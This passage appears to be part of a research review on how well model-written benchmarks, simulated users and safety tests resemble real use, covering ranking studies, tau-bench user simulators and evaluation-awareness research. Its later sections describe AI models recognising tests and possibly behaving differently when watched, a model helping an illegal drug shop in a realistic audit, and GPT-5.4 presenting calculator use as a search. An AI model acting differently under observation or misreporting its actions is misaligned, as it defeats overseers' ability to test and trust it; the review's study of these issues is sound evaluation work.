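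On a stricter CondaQA measure, which requires a system to answer a question correctly for all four versions of a passage, Llama's score fell from 51.2% to 36.4%, taking it from first place to last. Gill and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests can't reliably replace human ones even for comparing models. The warning is fair, but they have little data. The percentages fit totals of only 43 and 44 questions, so Llama's fall amounts to 16 questions answered correctly instead of 22, and chance could account for much of it.

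The perfect ranking in *YourBench* was easier to achieve because its eight models differed so widely. They ranged from Llama 2 7B, which averaged 50% on the original questions, to Qwen 2.5 72B, which averaged 85%, and almost any sensible benchmark would put those two in the right order. The middle of the ranking was much less secure. Llama 3 70B, Qwen 1 72B and Qwen 2.5 7B were almost 6 points apart on the original questions but within 0.6 points of one another on the new ones. The generated benchmark put these three in the right order, but the gaps were too small to be much help to a team choosing between them.

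Majurski and Matuszek's result of 0.91 also benefits from averaging over 12 datasets and from testing systems of very different sizes. It depends on the answer format too, since the same mix of generating models reached only 0.61 with open answers. But the format alone doesn't explain that drop, because open answers gave about 0.9 on the smaller group of datasets used to compare rewriting models. Their textbook questions, which recreated part of a harder exam benchmark called MMLU-Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the original.

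The test by van Elburg and colleagues is the most relevant for a team building a RAG system, because two of its four collections, Launchpad and Sales, have questions from real users of a company's assistants. They changed only the retriever's setup in one experiment and only the language model that wrote the answers in the other. The table gives Kendall's tau between the rankings from human questions and those from model-written questions, averaged over eight ways of scoring an answer.

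| Collection | Human questions | Retriever set-ups | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| ASQA | Chosen for their ambiguity | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Launchpad | Real users | 0.66 | −0.07 |
| Sales | Real users | 0.56 | −0.33 |

The rankings of retriever set-ups on generated and human questions agreed fairly well. The set-ups again differed a lot, passing on at most one, five or ten passages, and more passages usually gave better answers on both kinds of questions. But average agreement was just 0.08 for context precision, one of the eight scores, which measures whether the passages near the top of the search results are relevant. On the generated questions, this score was high for every set-up because the first passage was often enough, but on most of the human sets the one-passage set-up did clearly worse. A team that relied on this score with generated questions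 might wrongly conclude that one passage is enough.

For the choice of language model, agreement averages about zero across the four collections, so the generated questions were no better than guessing. With four or five models, a partial reversal like the one for Sales (a tau of −0.33) can easily arise by chance.

The questions may not be the main reason for this failure. The human reference answers averaged 70 words for Launchpad and 204 for Sales, while the generated ones were much shorter. Scores that count matching words will therefore favour wordy models on one set and brief models on the other. On Sales, all three such scores ranked the models in exactly opposite orders on the two sets. The human reference answers were also edited replies from the company's own assistants, which may have favoured whichever model those assistants used. But two scores that need no reference answer didn't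 agree either, with values of −0.20 on Launchpad and 0 on Sales, so the reference answers are probably not the only cause.

Questions written by a model might also favour systems built on that model. Van Elburg and colleagues suspect this happened with GPT-4o, which wrote their questions, and Rahmani and colleagues' plots show GPT-based search systems doing particularly well on GPT-4's queries. There is little sign of the effect elsewhere. Majurski and Matuszek looked for it and found that models rarely did best on their own questions. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the new version of CondaQA, gained only 3 points on it, while three of the other four systems gained more. Using a different company's model to write the questions is an easy precaution, but it would not have prevented the largest changes in rank described here.

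Writing style affects rankings more when models have similar scores. In the rewriting experiment by Truong and colleagues, the ranking of the ten models hardly changed, which they attribute to choosing models of very different ability. When they simulated the effect on the public DS-1000 leaderboard, where many models have similar scores, a change of writing style could move a model by up to 19 places. The simulation probably exaggerates the effect, because it changes one model's score and keeps the others fixed. In the experiment itself, models tended to do well and badly on the same styles, with a correlation of 0.84 on CoQA and 0.44 on DS-1000, and a change that affects every model in the same way doesn't change the ranking.

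## Does the same bias appear when a model plays the user in a conversation?

An agent that handles returns or books flights has to ask questions and act on the answers, so a single question can't test it. Many benchmarks therefore have a second language model play the customer. These simulated customers show some of the same bias. They are politer than people, send far fewer messages of two or three words, and usually reveal more of what they want at the start. But their messages are not consistently longer on average, and the typical simulator makes the test easier by less than the largest reported gap suggests.

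### How a simulated user works

Researchers call a model in this role a user simulator. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, the simulator receives instructions that the agent cannot see, describing who the customer is, what they want and what they would accept instead. The two take turns, and between messages the agent can look up or change information in a database. When the conversation ends, a program gives the agent a pass or a fail. To pass, the agent must have left the database exactly as it should be and given the customer any information the task required.

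Suppose the instructions describe a customer whose new silver kettle, order number 4471, leaks. The customer wants the same kettle in white or, if white has sold out, a refund to their card. A simulator might open with "Hi! I'd like to exchange the leaking kettle from order 4471 for the same model in white, please. If white is out of stock, could you refund my card instead?" A person might type "my kettle leaks" and add the rest only when the agent's replies call for it.

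| What the agent needs to know | Simulator | Person |
|---|---|---|
| The kettle leaks | First message | First message |
| The order number | First message | Second, when the agent asks |
| White, not silver | First message | Third, when the agent offers silver |
| Refund to the card | First message | Fourth, when the agent offers a voucher |

An agent that sends out a silver kettle as soon as it has the order number will fail with the person, but it will probably pass with the simulator, which has already told it the colour. The simulator's politeness makes no difference here, because a curt message like "leaking kettle order 4471 swap for white or refund card" tells the agent just as much. Politeness and tidy sentences are matters of style, which is separate from disclosure, meaning when and how completely the user gives information.

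### Politer, but not always wordier

The largest comparison on agent tasks is by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks, with three conversations per task, and then had 31 models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout. As the customer, GPT-4o used a politeness marker such as "please" or "thanks" in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's.

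Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison on 18 of the retail tasks, with about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was both the agent and the simulator. The simulator used politeness markers in 39.2% of its messages, while people used them in 19.9% of theirs. It also asked questions in 18.8% of its messages, compared with 9.8% for people. Politeness differed much less between groups of participants, whose rates ranged from 15.6% to 24.0%.

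In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the simulator's messages were no longer than people's. They averaged 13.4 words, while the averages for the groups of human participants ranged from 11.2 to 14.8. This conflicts with Zhou and colleagues, who concluded that simulators are too wordy. The instructions may explain part of the conflict, because they told both people and simulators to open with a fixed greeting and an email address. Without that rule, a simulator would most naturally explain everything in its opening message. The averages could also hide a difference in spread, as they did with the shortened encyclopedia queries, and Seshadri and colleagues don't report how many messages were very short.

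### Saying everything at once

The clearest figures on how much users reveal in their first message come from chatbot logs. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, split the goals of real conversations into parts and had a language model label which parts each message expressed. Real users expressed 56% of their goal by the end of the first message. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, simulating users with the same goals, expressed between 70% and 77%, even though their prompt described users as lazy typists and instructed the models to spread information over several messages.

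On 50 of the τ-bench tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. This measure is cruder because it counts words instead of facts and rises automatically when a conversation is short. Zhou and colleagues also print a pair of conversations as an example of early disclosure, but the pair is weak evidence. A person and GPT-4o both ask to return an air purifier and give a name and ZIP code only when the agent asks. The person then needs eight turns and GPT-4o needs three, but the agent failed to find the person's account on the first attempt.

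The pattern also appears outside customer service. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, collected 2,124 conversations in which 146 people planned trips, meals, gifts or a course of study with an assistant, and 1,856 in which models played the user. People more often worked step by step, while the models more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The two groups had different sets of tasks and partly different assistants, which may explain some of the difference.

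Disclosure also helps people recognise a simulator. In *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), annotators read pairs of customer-service chats, one with a real customer and one with a simulated customer who had the same profile. They picked the one they thought was real and ticked their reasons from a fixed list. When the simulators were general-purpose models, the annotators were right more than 98% of the time.

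| Reason for judging the simulator non-human | Gemini | Doubao Pro | Doubao Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| No typos, fillers or other slips | 96.6% | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| Too much information at once | 87.2% | 78.2% | 78.4% |
| Too cooperative | 81.0% | 85.8% | 82.2% |
| Sentences too neatly structured | 43.4% | 50.6% | 41.2% |
| Too polite | 0.4% | 14.0% | 2.8% |
| Too formal | 4.0% | 1.4% | 1.2% |

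The annotators' guide listed most of these signs, including typos and information given all at once, which probably raised those figures. But it also listed excessive politeness as a key sign, and annotators still rarely chose it.

The simulators may still have been more polite than real customers, since a judge who has already noticed something more obvious may not bother to tick politeness. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did find excess politeness, using three months of records, covering 2.12 million actions, from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video and shopping app. Models had to predict what each user would do next, including what they would write to customer service. The models overestimated how likely users were to act at all, made different users too similar, and wrote messages that were unrealistically positive and polite. They had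 particular trouble imitating dissatisfied customers.

### How much easier is the test?

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

The typical gap is smaller. The team grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the gaps between the agent's success rates with a simulator and with people. This average was about 12 percentage points for the median general-purpose simulator, and a simulator can't overstate the overall success rate by more than its average gap. The three sets of human conversations differed from one another by about 8 points on the same measure. The closest simulator, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also differed from people by about 8 points, so it predicted the agent's success about as well as another group of people would have.

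The choice of model to simulate the user can shift scores by a similar amount. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulator. The agent's success rate was 67.8% when GPT-4o played the user and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

How closely the simulator matches real users also depends on who those users are. The team had selected the 18 tasks so that the agent succeeded 50% of the time with the simulator. With American participants, it succeeded 45.2% of the time. The rate was 50.6% for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the difference remained after the team adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants under 35 in the other three countries, success rates ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%.

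The simulator did not make every task easier. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its success rate with the simulator had been 60%. The first result is probably partly due to chance. The team chose the hardest tasks because the agent had failed all five simulated runs, which can happen through bad luck, so new runs with the same simulator would probably have produced some successes too.

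*TRACER* uses customer-service chats in which success means that the customer leaves contact details. Most general-purpose simulators made this test harder. Real customers left their details in 51.2% of chats. Doubao Pro's simulated customers did so in 79.7%, but the rates for the other five models ranged from 40.8% down to 5.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's simulated customers seemed too cooperative to annotators in 81% of cases, yet they left their details less often than real customers did, so a simulator can answer questions readily and still be too reluctant to leave contact details.

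### Politeness or disclosure?

Zhou and colleagues argue that simulators create an "easy mode" because they volunteer information, put up with the agent's mistakes and never get properly frustrated. No experiment has isolated these causes, but the existing evidence makes politeness an unlikely cause.

Politeness had little effect in the only test that changed it alone. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to use polite phrases at most once or twice in a conversation, the agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%. With five runs per task, the agent succeeded in 42 of 90 runs instead of 45, a difference that could easily be chance. Politeness wasn't associated with success among the human participants either. The politest group, speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 and over, had the lowest success rate, at 33.4%, although this group had only 22 people.

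Disclosure is a better candidate, mainly because the mechanism is clear, since an agent can't skip a question whose answer it already has. The failures also fit this explanation to some extent. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator, and blamed the user in 62.2% and 40.0% of them, respectively. They attributed the human failures to ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance with the instructions.

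But some of those failures may come from the role-play. A participant can misread a card that says they want a white kettle, while a real customer knows what they want. A participant might also be happy with an outcome that doesn't match the card. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, of the conversations that failed the automatic check, people considered 70.6% successful. The team used a language model to remove conversations in which participants had not played their part properly. This should reduce the problem, but it may also have removed some participants who were vague in the way real customers are. So real customers might be easier or harder for the agent than these participants.

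The differences between simulators don't support the disclosure explanation. Zhou and colleagues scored how closely each simulator's pattern of disclosure matched people's, using the length of its messages, the number of names and codes in them, and how much it wrote early on. If disclosure were the main cause, simulators with a more human pattern should also produce success rates closer to those with human users. Across the 27 general-purpose simulators, the correlation between the two, calculated from the published scores, is about zero, as it is for style. This is weak evidence against either explanation, because success rates with most simulators were already nearly as close to the human rates as the sets of human conversations were to one another, which leaves little variation to explain.

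The team also told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and push back. The share of its words in the first two messages fell from 43% to 38%, and the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, both closer to the human figures of 32% and 11%. Yet the average gap between its success rates and people's grew from 18 to 29 points. The prompt changed several behaviours at once and made the model express doubt roughly twice as often as people did, so this result can't isolate the effect of disclosure timing. A better test would keep the simulator's wording the same and change only the timing of each fact.

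### Models trained on users' messages

Developers can train a model on what users wrote instead of telling an assistant to act like a user. Naous and colleagues did this with UserLM-8B. Gul and colleagues found that such models sound more natural than assistants but often drift from their goal or stop before stating all of it. Their own model, UserLM-2.0, gets the same kind of training, followed by a second stage.

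1. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the user's side of about 168,000 conversations from WildChat, a public log of chatbot use.
2. The model then held conversations with an assistant about new goals, and each complete conversation received a score.
3. Reinforcement learning made the behaviour in high-scoring conversations more likely.
4. After every 25 training steps, the team retrained a small detector to tell the model's latest conversations from real ones.

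The score in the second step is

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the model copies its instructions, repeats itself or acts as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the goal's parts that the model expresses, naturalness is 1 if it fools the detector and 0 if not, and termination is 0.2 for stopping once everything is covered or −0.2 for stopping too early. A conversation that covers three of four parts, fools the detector and stops too early scores 0.75 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.55. The model sees only a vague version of the goal, while the coverage judge has a more detailed list, so paraphrasing the instructions adds little to the score.

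Retraining the detector was essential. When the detector stayed fixed, the model learned within 75 steps to write fewer, much longer messages, which fooled that detector but few other detectors.

To compare simulators, the team counted a conversation as valid if it had no quality errors, ended properly, covered at least 80% of the goal and fooled at least one of three detectors.

| User | Goal covered | Fooled a detector | Valid | Words per part of the goal |
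|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told to act as a user | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% | 83 |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% | 204 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% | 59 |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% | 34 |

UserLM-2.0 improves on both style and disclosure. Of the simulators the team plotted, it reveals the parts of a goal in the order closest to that of real users. It still uses nearly twice as many words as real users for each part of a goal. For goals with seven parts, only 12.6% of its conversations were valid, compared with 82% of real ones.

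The naturalness figure also comes from a lenient test, since fooling one of three detectors is enough to pass. A detector trained to recognise UserLM-2.0 gave the model's conversations an average 9.4% probability of being real, compared with 96.4% for real conversations. The equivalent figure after the first stage of training alone was 25.3%, so reinforcement learning made the model easier for a specialised detector to spot.

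Gul and colleagues trained and tested UserLM-2.0 only on chatbot conversations, so it is unclear how well it would work in tests of agents. UserLM-8B did badly as the user in τ-bench. It put an average of 4.8 names, codes or similar details into each message, compared with 2.6 for people, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The agent being tested succeeded less often with UserLM-8B than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to UserLM-8B's failure to follow the instructions, not to greater realism.

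The results for *TRACER*, a simulator trained on 8,040 real customer-service chats, also show that a model can sound like a user without behaving like one. After training on the customers' messages alone, the model was already hard to recognise, with annotators picking the real customer only 61.8% of the time. But it left contact details in just 12.2% of chats, compared with 51.2% for real customers. A second training stage rewarded it for matching the real customer's level of interest, both during the chat and at its end. That raised the rate to 50.5% and lowered the annotators' accuracy to 49.5%, no better than guessing.

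This simulator ranked seven assistants in almost the same order as people role-playing the same kinds of customers did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.88. With all seven assistants, the simulated customers left their details more often than the role-players did, by 7 to 20 percentage points. The role-players covered only 100 of the 734 situations, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but on these figures the simulator was useful for ranking the assistants but not for estimating how often each would succeed.

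## Do model-written safety tests give themselves away by their wording?

Wording gives model-written safety tests away to some extent, but probably less than a prompt's layout or the events it describes. Models are more likely to classify a prompt as a test when its text is formal and technical. They also identify many safety tests because the situation looks staged, and rewriting the prompt in casual language wouldn't change that.

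Realism matters more in safety tests than in tests of knowledge. A model that recognises a maths test still has to solve the problems, but one that recognises a test of honesty could be honest only during the test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model has this ability and acts on it, its results, good or bad, may not carry over to real use. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, argue that some models may misbehave in tests because safety researchers seem to expect it.

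At least three kinds of cue can reveal a test. Suppose evaluators ask an AI agent to check a company's invoices because they want to see how it reacts to fraud.

| Cue | In the test | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Style of the text | "Please conduct a comprehensive reconciliation of all third-quarter invoices." | "can you check the q3 invoices" |
| Scenario | The first folder contains an email in which a director admits to fraud | The invoices contain a few typing errors |
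| Technical environment | The agent has a special tool for alerting a regulator, and every file has the same date | The agent has the company's usual software and files |

Using the casual request in the test would leave the director's email and the odd tool in place.

### Thousands of questions from a model

Model-written safety tests became common after *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023), which presented 154 datasets on models' personality, politics, ethics and attitudes to power. For each trait, the researchers asked a model for statements that a person with the trait would agree with and others would not, and then for the reverse. They drew 5,000 samples of each kind, used a second model to estimate how well each statement fitted its label, and kept up to 500 of each kind. They then turned each remaining statement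 into a yes/no question about whether the tested model would say it.

For multiple-choice questions about the risks of advanced AI, the team also gave the model a few handwritten examples. One of the resulting questions is whether the model would want to become President of the United States, after an introduction about "the very highest echelons of American political power".

Crowdworkers checked samples from 133 of the datasets. They rated the questions' relevance at 4.4 out of 5 on average and found 95.5% of the labels correct. These checks did not cover realism, and few users would ask an assistant such questions, however they were worded.

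A later analysis looked at the 24,500 multiple-choice questions on AI risk in this collection, about a third of them written by people. Human-written and model-written questions should give similar results within each of the 16 categories, but they often didn't. The share of risky answers differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku gave power-seeking answers to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

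Style may have contributed to the gap. When the analysts asked a language model how the two groups of questions differed, it listed formality and readability, but also real-world context and topic. The gap shrank to 2 or 3 points when a newer model wrote new questions after being told which topics the human-written ones covered. This suggests topic mattered a good deal, although the newer model may also have written better questions. Both groups contained errors, and a judge model rated the human-written questions lower for quality, so they were not a gold standard. The analysts did not measure whether models recognised either group as a test.

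### What a probe picks up

Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself suggest that it is. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by applying a linear probe to the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. A linear probe is a direction in the space of activations that researchers use to measure how strongly a concept is present.

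1. They wrote pairs of short texts that differ only in the answer. In one pair, the question is whether the model is undergoing an evaluation, and the answer is "yes" in one text and "no" in the other.
2. They recorded the activations at the answer, took the average difference between the two kinds of text, and scaled it to length 1. This gave the direction v.
3. To score a new prompt of T tokens, they measured how far the activation h at each token points along v and averaged the results: score = (1/T) Σ h·v.
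4. They chose the threshold that best separated test prompts from deployment prompts in a labelled dataset, and used the same threshold everywhere else.

On the labelled dataset, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816, meaning it ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random deployment prompt about 82% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and prompt length alone scored 0.584, so length was a weak sign of a test, at least in that dataset.

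The team then applied the probe to four datasets that researchers use to study deception.

| Dataset | Prompts classed as test-like |
|---|---|
| AI Liar | 37.0% |
| Roleplaying | 80.6% |
| Sandbagging | 94.2% |
| Insider Trading | 100% |

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that AI Liar scored lower because its entries are concise and resemble real situations. They didn't test this explanation, which doesn't separate the effect of writing style from that of the scenario. The datasets also differ in other ways. For Sandbagging and Insider Trading, the team analysed whole conversations in which another model had played an honest or a deceptive assistant. To test whether concision matters, researchers could shorten the entries of one dataset without changing their content and score them again.

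Layout may explain much of what probes for evaluation awareness detect. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from chat users' messages of similar length. A language model then rewrote the users' messages as benchmark items, for example by adding four lettered answer options, and the probe classed 94.5% of them as tests. When the language model instead made the messages academic and impersonal but kept them free-form, the probe classed about 0% as tests.

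This is the cleanest comparison of style alone, and it found no effect. But the probe was trained to separate benchmarks from chat, and lettered options distinguish them so well that it could do this without using tone. The model may still represent tone in a way this probe misses. The probe also classified none of the harmful requests in two well-known safety datasets as tests, which fits poorly with the high rates Nguyen and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and trained their probes on different examples.

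Layout also misleads models when they are asked whether something is a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues tested 37 open models. The best had an AUROC of 0.714 on ordinary transcripts, but no model exceeded 0.622 on Devbunova's prompts, some of which have a benchmark layout but aren't tests. Some models called almost everything in that layout a test, including rewritten messages from real users.

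### Formal writing and suspicion

Baek and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that style matters. They had GPT-5 write 100 pairs of paragraphs, one in the style of an AI researcher and one in the style of an ordinary user. The researcher style had technical vocabulary, long sentences, detailed descriptions and citations. They then asked several models whether they were in an evaluation or in real use. The researcher style raised the share of "evaluation" answers by 13 to 27 percentage points, whatever the system prompt said about the situation. Even when the system prompt said that the model was deployed, the models answered "evaluation" 15% to 55% of the time.

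These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary model-written question. The researcher-style paragraph the team printed cites a technical standard and two papers in its first sentence, while a long question about parking permits cites nothing. The ordinary-user counterpart to the researcher-style paragraph is also about a different subject, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate style. Having to choose between "evaluation" and "real use" may have made the models more suspicious in general, but it can't easily explain the difference between the styles, because they faced the same choice for both.

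Models' own explanations don't settle how much style matters. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked small open models to classify prompts and explain why. Formatting and artificial details made up over 90% of the stated reasons in models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, and about 60% in models with around 12 billion. Most of the larger models' other reasons involved recognising a known benchmark or working out a prompt's purpose. But the formatting category includes both multiple-choice layout and stiff, formal phrasing, so the figures don't show how often phrasing was the reason. The stated reasons may also differ from the real ones.

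A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts a safety test only if it changes what the model does, and there is little evidence that formal style has this effect. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests and 18.1% of those with an academic framing. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, but it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real, so models behaving better because they are being tested can't explain both drops. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) reports that in one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, test-like wording made answers longer and more hedged but had little effect on whether they were correct.

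The best available estimate is therefore that style adds 13 to 27 points to suspicion, when the contrast in style is exaggerated and the model is asked a direct question. The effect of style on misbehaviour, which it could increase or hide, is unknown. Researchers could measure it by writing one safety scenario in several styles, keeping the facts and tools the same, and comparing what the model does.

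### Staged scenarios and simulated tools

Tests of AI agents provide better evidence on the other two cues. Many use Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic in which one model, the auditor, simulates the user and the whole environment. It writes the system prompt, the user's messages and the results of the tested model's tool calls.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute distinguished between models recognising a test by its task and recognising it by its environment. They built a version of Petri that imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and gave it ordinary tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code. Three Claude models then compared these simulated sessions with real ones and had to say which was the test. The best was right 62% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. The models recognised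 the test much more reliably in scenarios that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, often because the stakes were so high.

The same auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the users' messages for both the ordinary tasks and the sabotage scenarios, so its wording was not enough to reveal that the ordinary tasks were tests. Users' messages are only a small part of a coding session, though, so wording could matter more in a plain chat.

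Models often suggest, unprompted, that they may be in a test. Across the sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. The corresponding rates for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. Souly and colleagues think some of this suspicion may be unavoidable, because models are probably not yet used in such high-stakes situations.

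Newer models are better at telling audits from real use. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models an audit next to a real transcript and asked which was more realistic. An audit indistinguishable from real use would be picked 50% of the time.

The team tried to make audits more realistic by having the auditor draft four versions of each step. A copy of the tested model criticised each draft, the auditor revised it twice, and the copy picked the most realistic version. This goes further than an existing realism filter, which scores each step and triggers a rewrite only if the score is too low.

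| Tested model | Standard audit wins | Revised audit wins |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Part of the remaining gap comes from the subject, because an audit about sabotage looks unusual beside real transcripts of ordinary chats and coding sessions. To remove this difference, Ahlqvist and colleagues re-created 50 real coding sessions, starting from the user's first message, and compared each with the original. The re-creations still had a win rate below 20% against Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, even with the better of the two methods tested. The comparison stopped before the user's second message, so the user's style can explain little of this gap. The simulated files and tool results are more likely causes.

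Their second method runs the tested model inside real coding software such as Claude Code, although the auditor still makes up the tool results. In a separate set of coding tests, the method raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. It also did better than the realism filter for all five models in those tests.

More realistic audits also changed how the models behaved. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed more concerning behaviour than in standard audits, and GPT-5.5 showed less. In one audit, Sonnet 4.6 played the shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. In the standard version, the system prompt described the market openly, the user bluntly asked for a drug, and the model refused. In the revised version, the system prompt read like ordinary shop software and the user wrote like a regular customer. This time the model searched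 for sellers and ranked them, and did not stop until the next turn.

Wording may have contributed to this, but the revision also made the harm less obvious. Across all the audits, revised versions were longer and built up to the harmful request more slowly, so the change in behaviour can't be attributed to style, or even to lower suspicion. Revision can also make an audit stray from what it was meant to test. For GPT-5.5, a score for how well the audits followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

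### Replaying real conversations

A developer with access to real conversations doesn't have to invent the user. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes an older model's reply, and has a new model answer instead. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of these replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and almost 100% of traditional evaluations such as coding benchmarks. Replay keeps the user's wording, the user's problem and much of the technical environment, so the result can't show which of them matters most.

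*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, uses about 1.3 million conversations to forecast how often new models would misbehave after release. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model would use the browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments. Tests with real wording can therefore still give inaccurate forecasts if the simulated tools behave differently from the real ones.

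Outside researchers can replay public chat logs, but the resulting forecasts are less accurate. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. Replay also can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so developers still have to invent scenarios for rare but serious risks such as sabotage.

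## How can one measure whether questions resemble what users ask?

Realism depends on who the users are, so a team has to decide whose questions to match before it calculates anything.

### Which users?

People type very little into search boxes. *CASTLE* (Wei, Liu et al., 2026) analysed 7,165 real queries to Airbnb's natural-language search and found a median length of three words, the same as on the car marketplace. People write more to chatbots, but how much depends on the task. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected about 24,000 conversations with chatbots that can search the web and found that factual lookups were far shorter than other requests. It also measured two benchmarks written by experts: SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, and BrowseComp, whose questions deliberately combine many constraints.

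*ThoughtTrace* (2026) collects examples of ordinary chatbot use. *PromptPrint* (2026) takes 20 prompts from each of 1,034 users in the public WildChat log, and *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) selects the WildChat prompts that ask for a story.

| Who wrote the questions | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb searchers | 4.4 words | 3 words |
| Chatbot users (*ThoughtTrace*) | – | 13 tokens, roughly 10 words |
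| WildChat users (*PromptPrint*) | 187 characters | 98 characters |
| Experts, SimpleQA | 16.3 words | – |
| *Search Arena* users, factual lookups | 17.2 words | – |
| *Search Arena* users, other requests | 66.7 words | – |
| Experts, BrowseComp | 103.3 words | – |
| WildChat users asking for a story | – | 114 words |

A generated question of 16 words is about five times as long as the typical Airbnb query, but about average for a factual question to a chatbot that searches the web. The figures also depend on how each team chose its sample. The story prompts all have at least 20 words because shorter ones were excluded, and the people in *Search Arena* were comparing models on a public site, which may have made their requests more elaborate. Where both the mean and the median are available, the median better represents a typical user. The mean in *PromptPrint* is nearly twice the median,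 probably because a few people paste in long texts.

The choice of reference can also change which generated questions look best. Ventirozos and colleagues ranked their nine prompts by how closely the car queries they produced matched each set of human queries. The ranking based on live traffic agreed almost perfectly with the one based on searches that annotators made up freely (Kendall's tau of 0.944), but much less with the one based on queries that annotators wrote from scenario cards (0.500). There were only 156 free searches, so a small reference set can be useful if its writers are free to ask what they like.

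### Tests that need not match users

Short, vague questions would make BrowseComp a worse test, because it is meant to test whether a system can satisfy many constraints at once. Other tests have to include requests that real users rarely make. Wei and colleagues, for example, keep generating queries after launch because real traffic contains few searches for unusual properties.

Safety testers may also need unnatural questions. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PQR*, compared several ways of generating questions that make a shopping assistant fail. With GPT-5-mini as the generating model, the method that most often drew unsafe replies succeeded with 22.8% of its questions, and it also had the lowest realism score, 1.74 out of 5. (With another generating model, the same method drew the fewest unsafe replies, so unnatural questions don't always work better.)

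Kucia and Gawlik similarly defend their generated university questions as a test of whether the system can find the right page anywhere in the collection. The generated questions covered 165 sources, while the student questions that had a source covered only 53. The defence is reasonable for a coverage test, but their own results show that it fails when a team uses such a test to choose a system for everyday use.

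| Retriever | Hit@5, generated | Hit@5, students | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, by meaning | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Qdrant, by meaning | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Qdrant, by meaning and keywords | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

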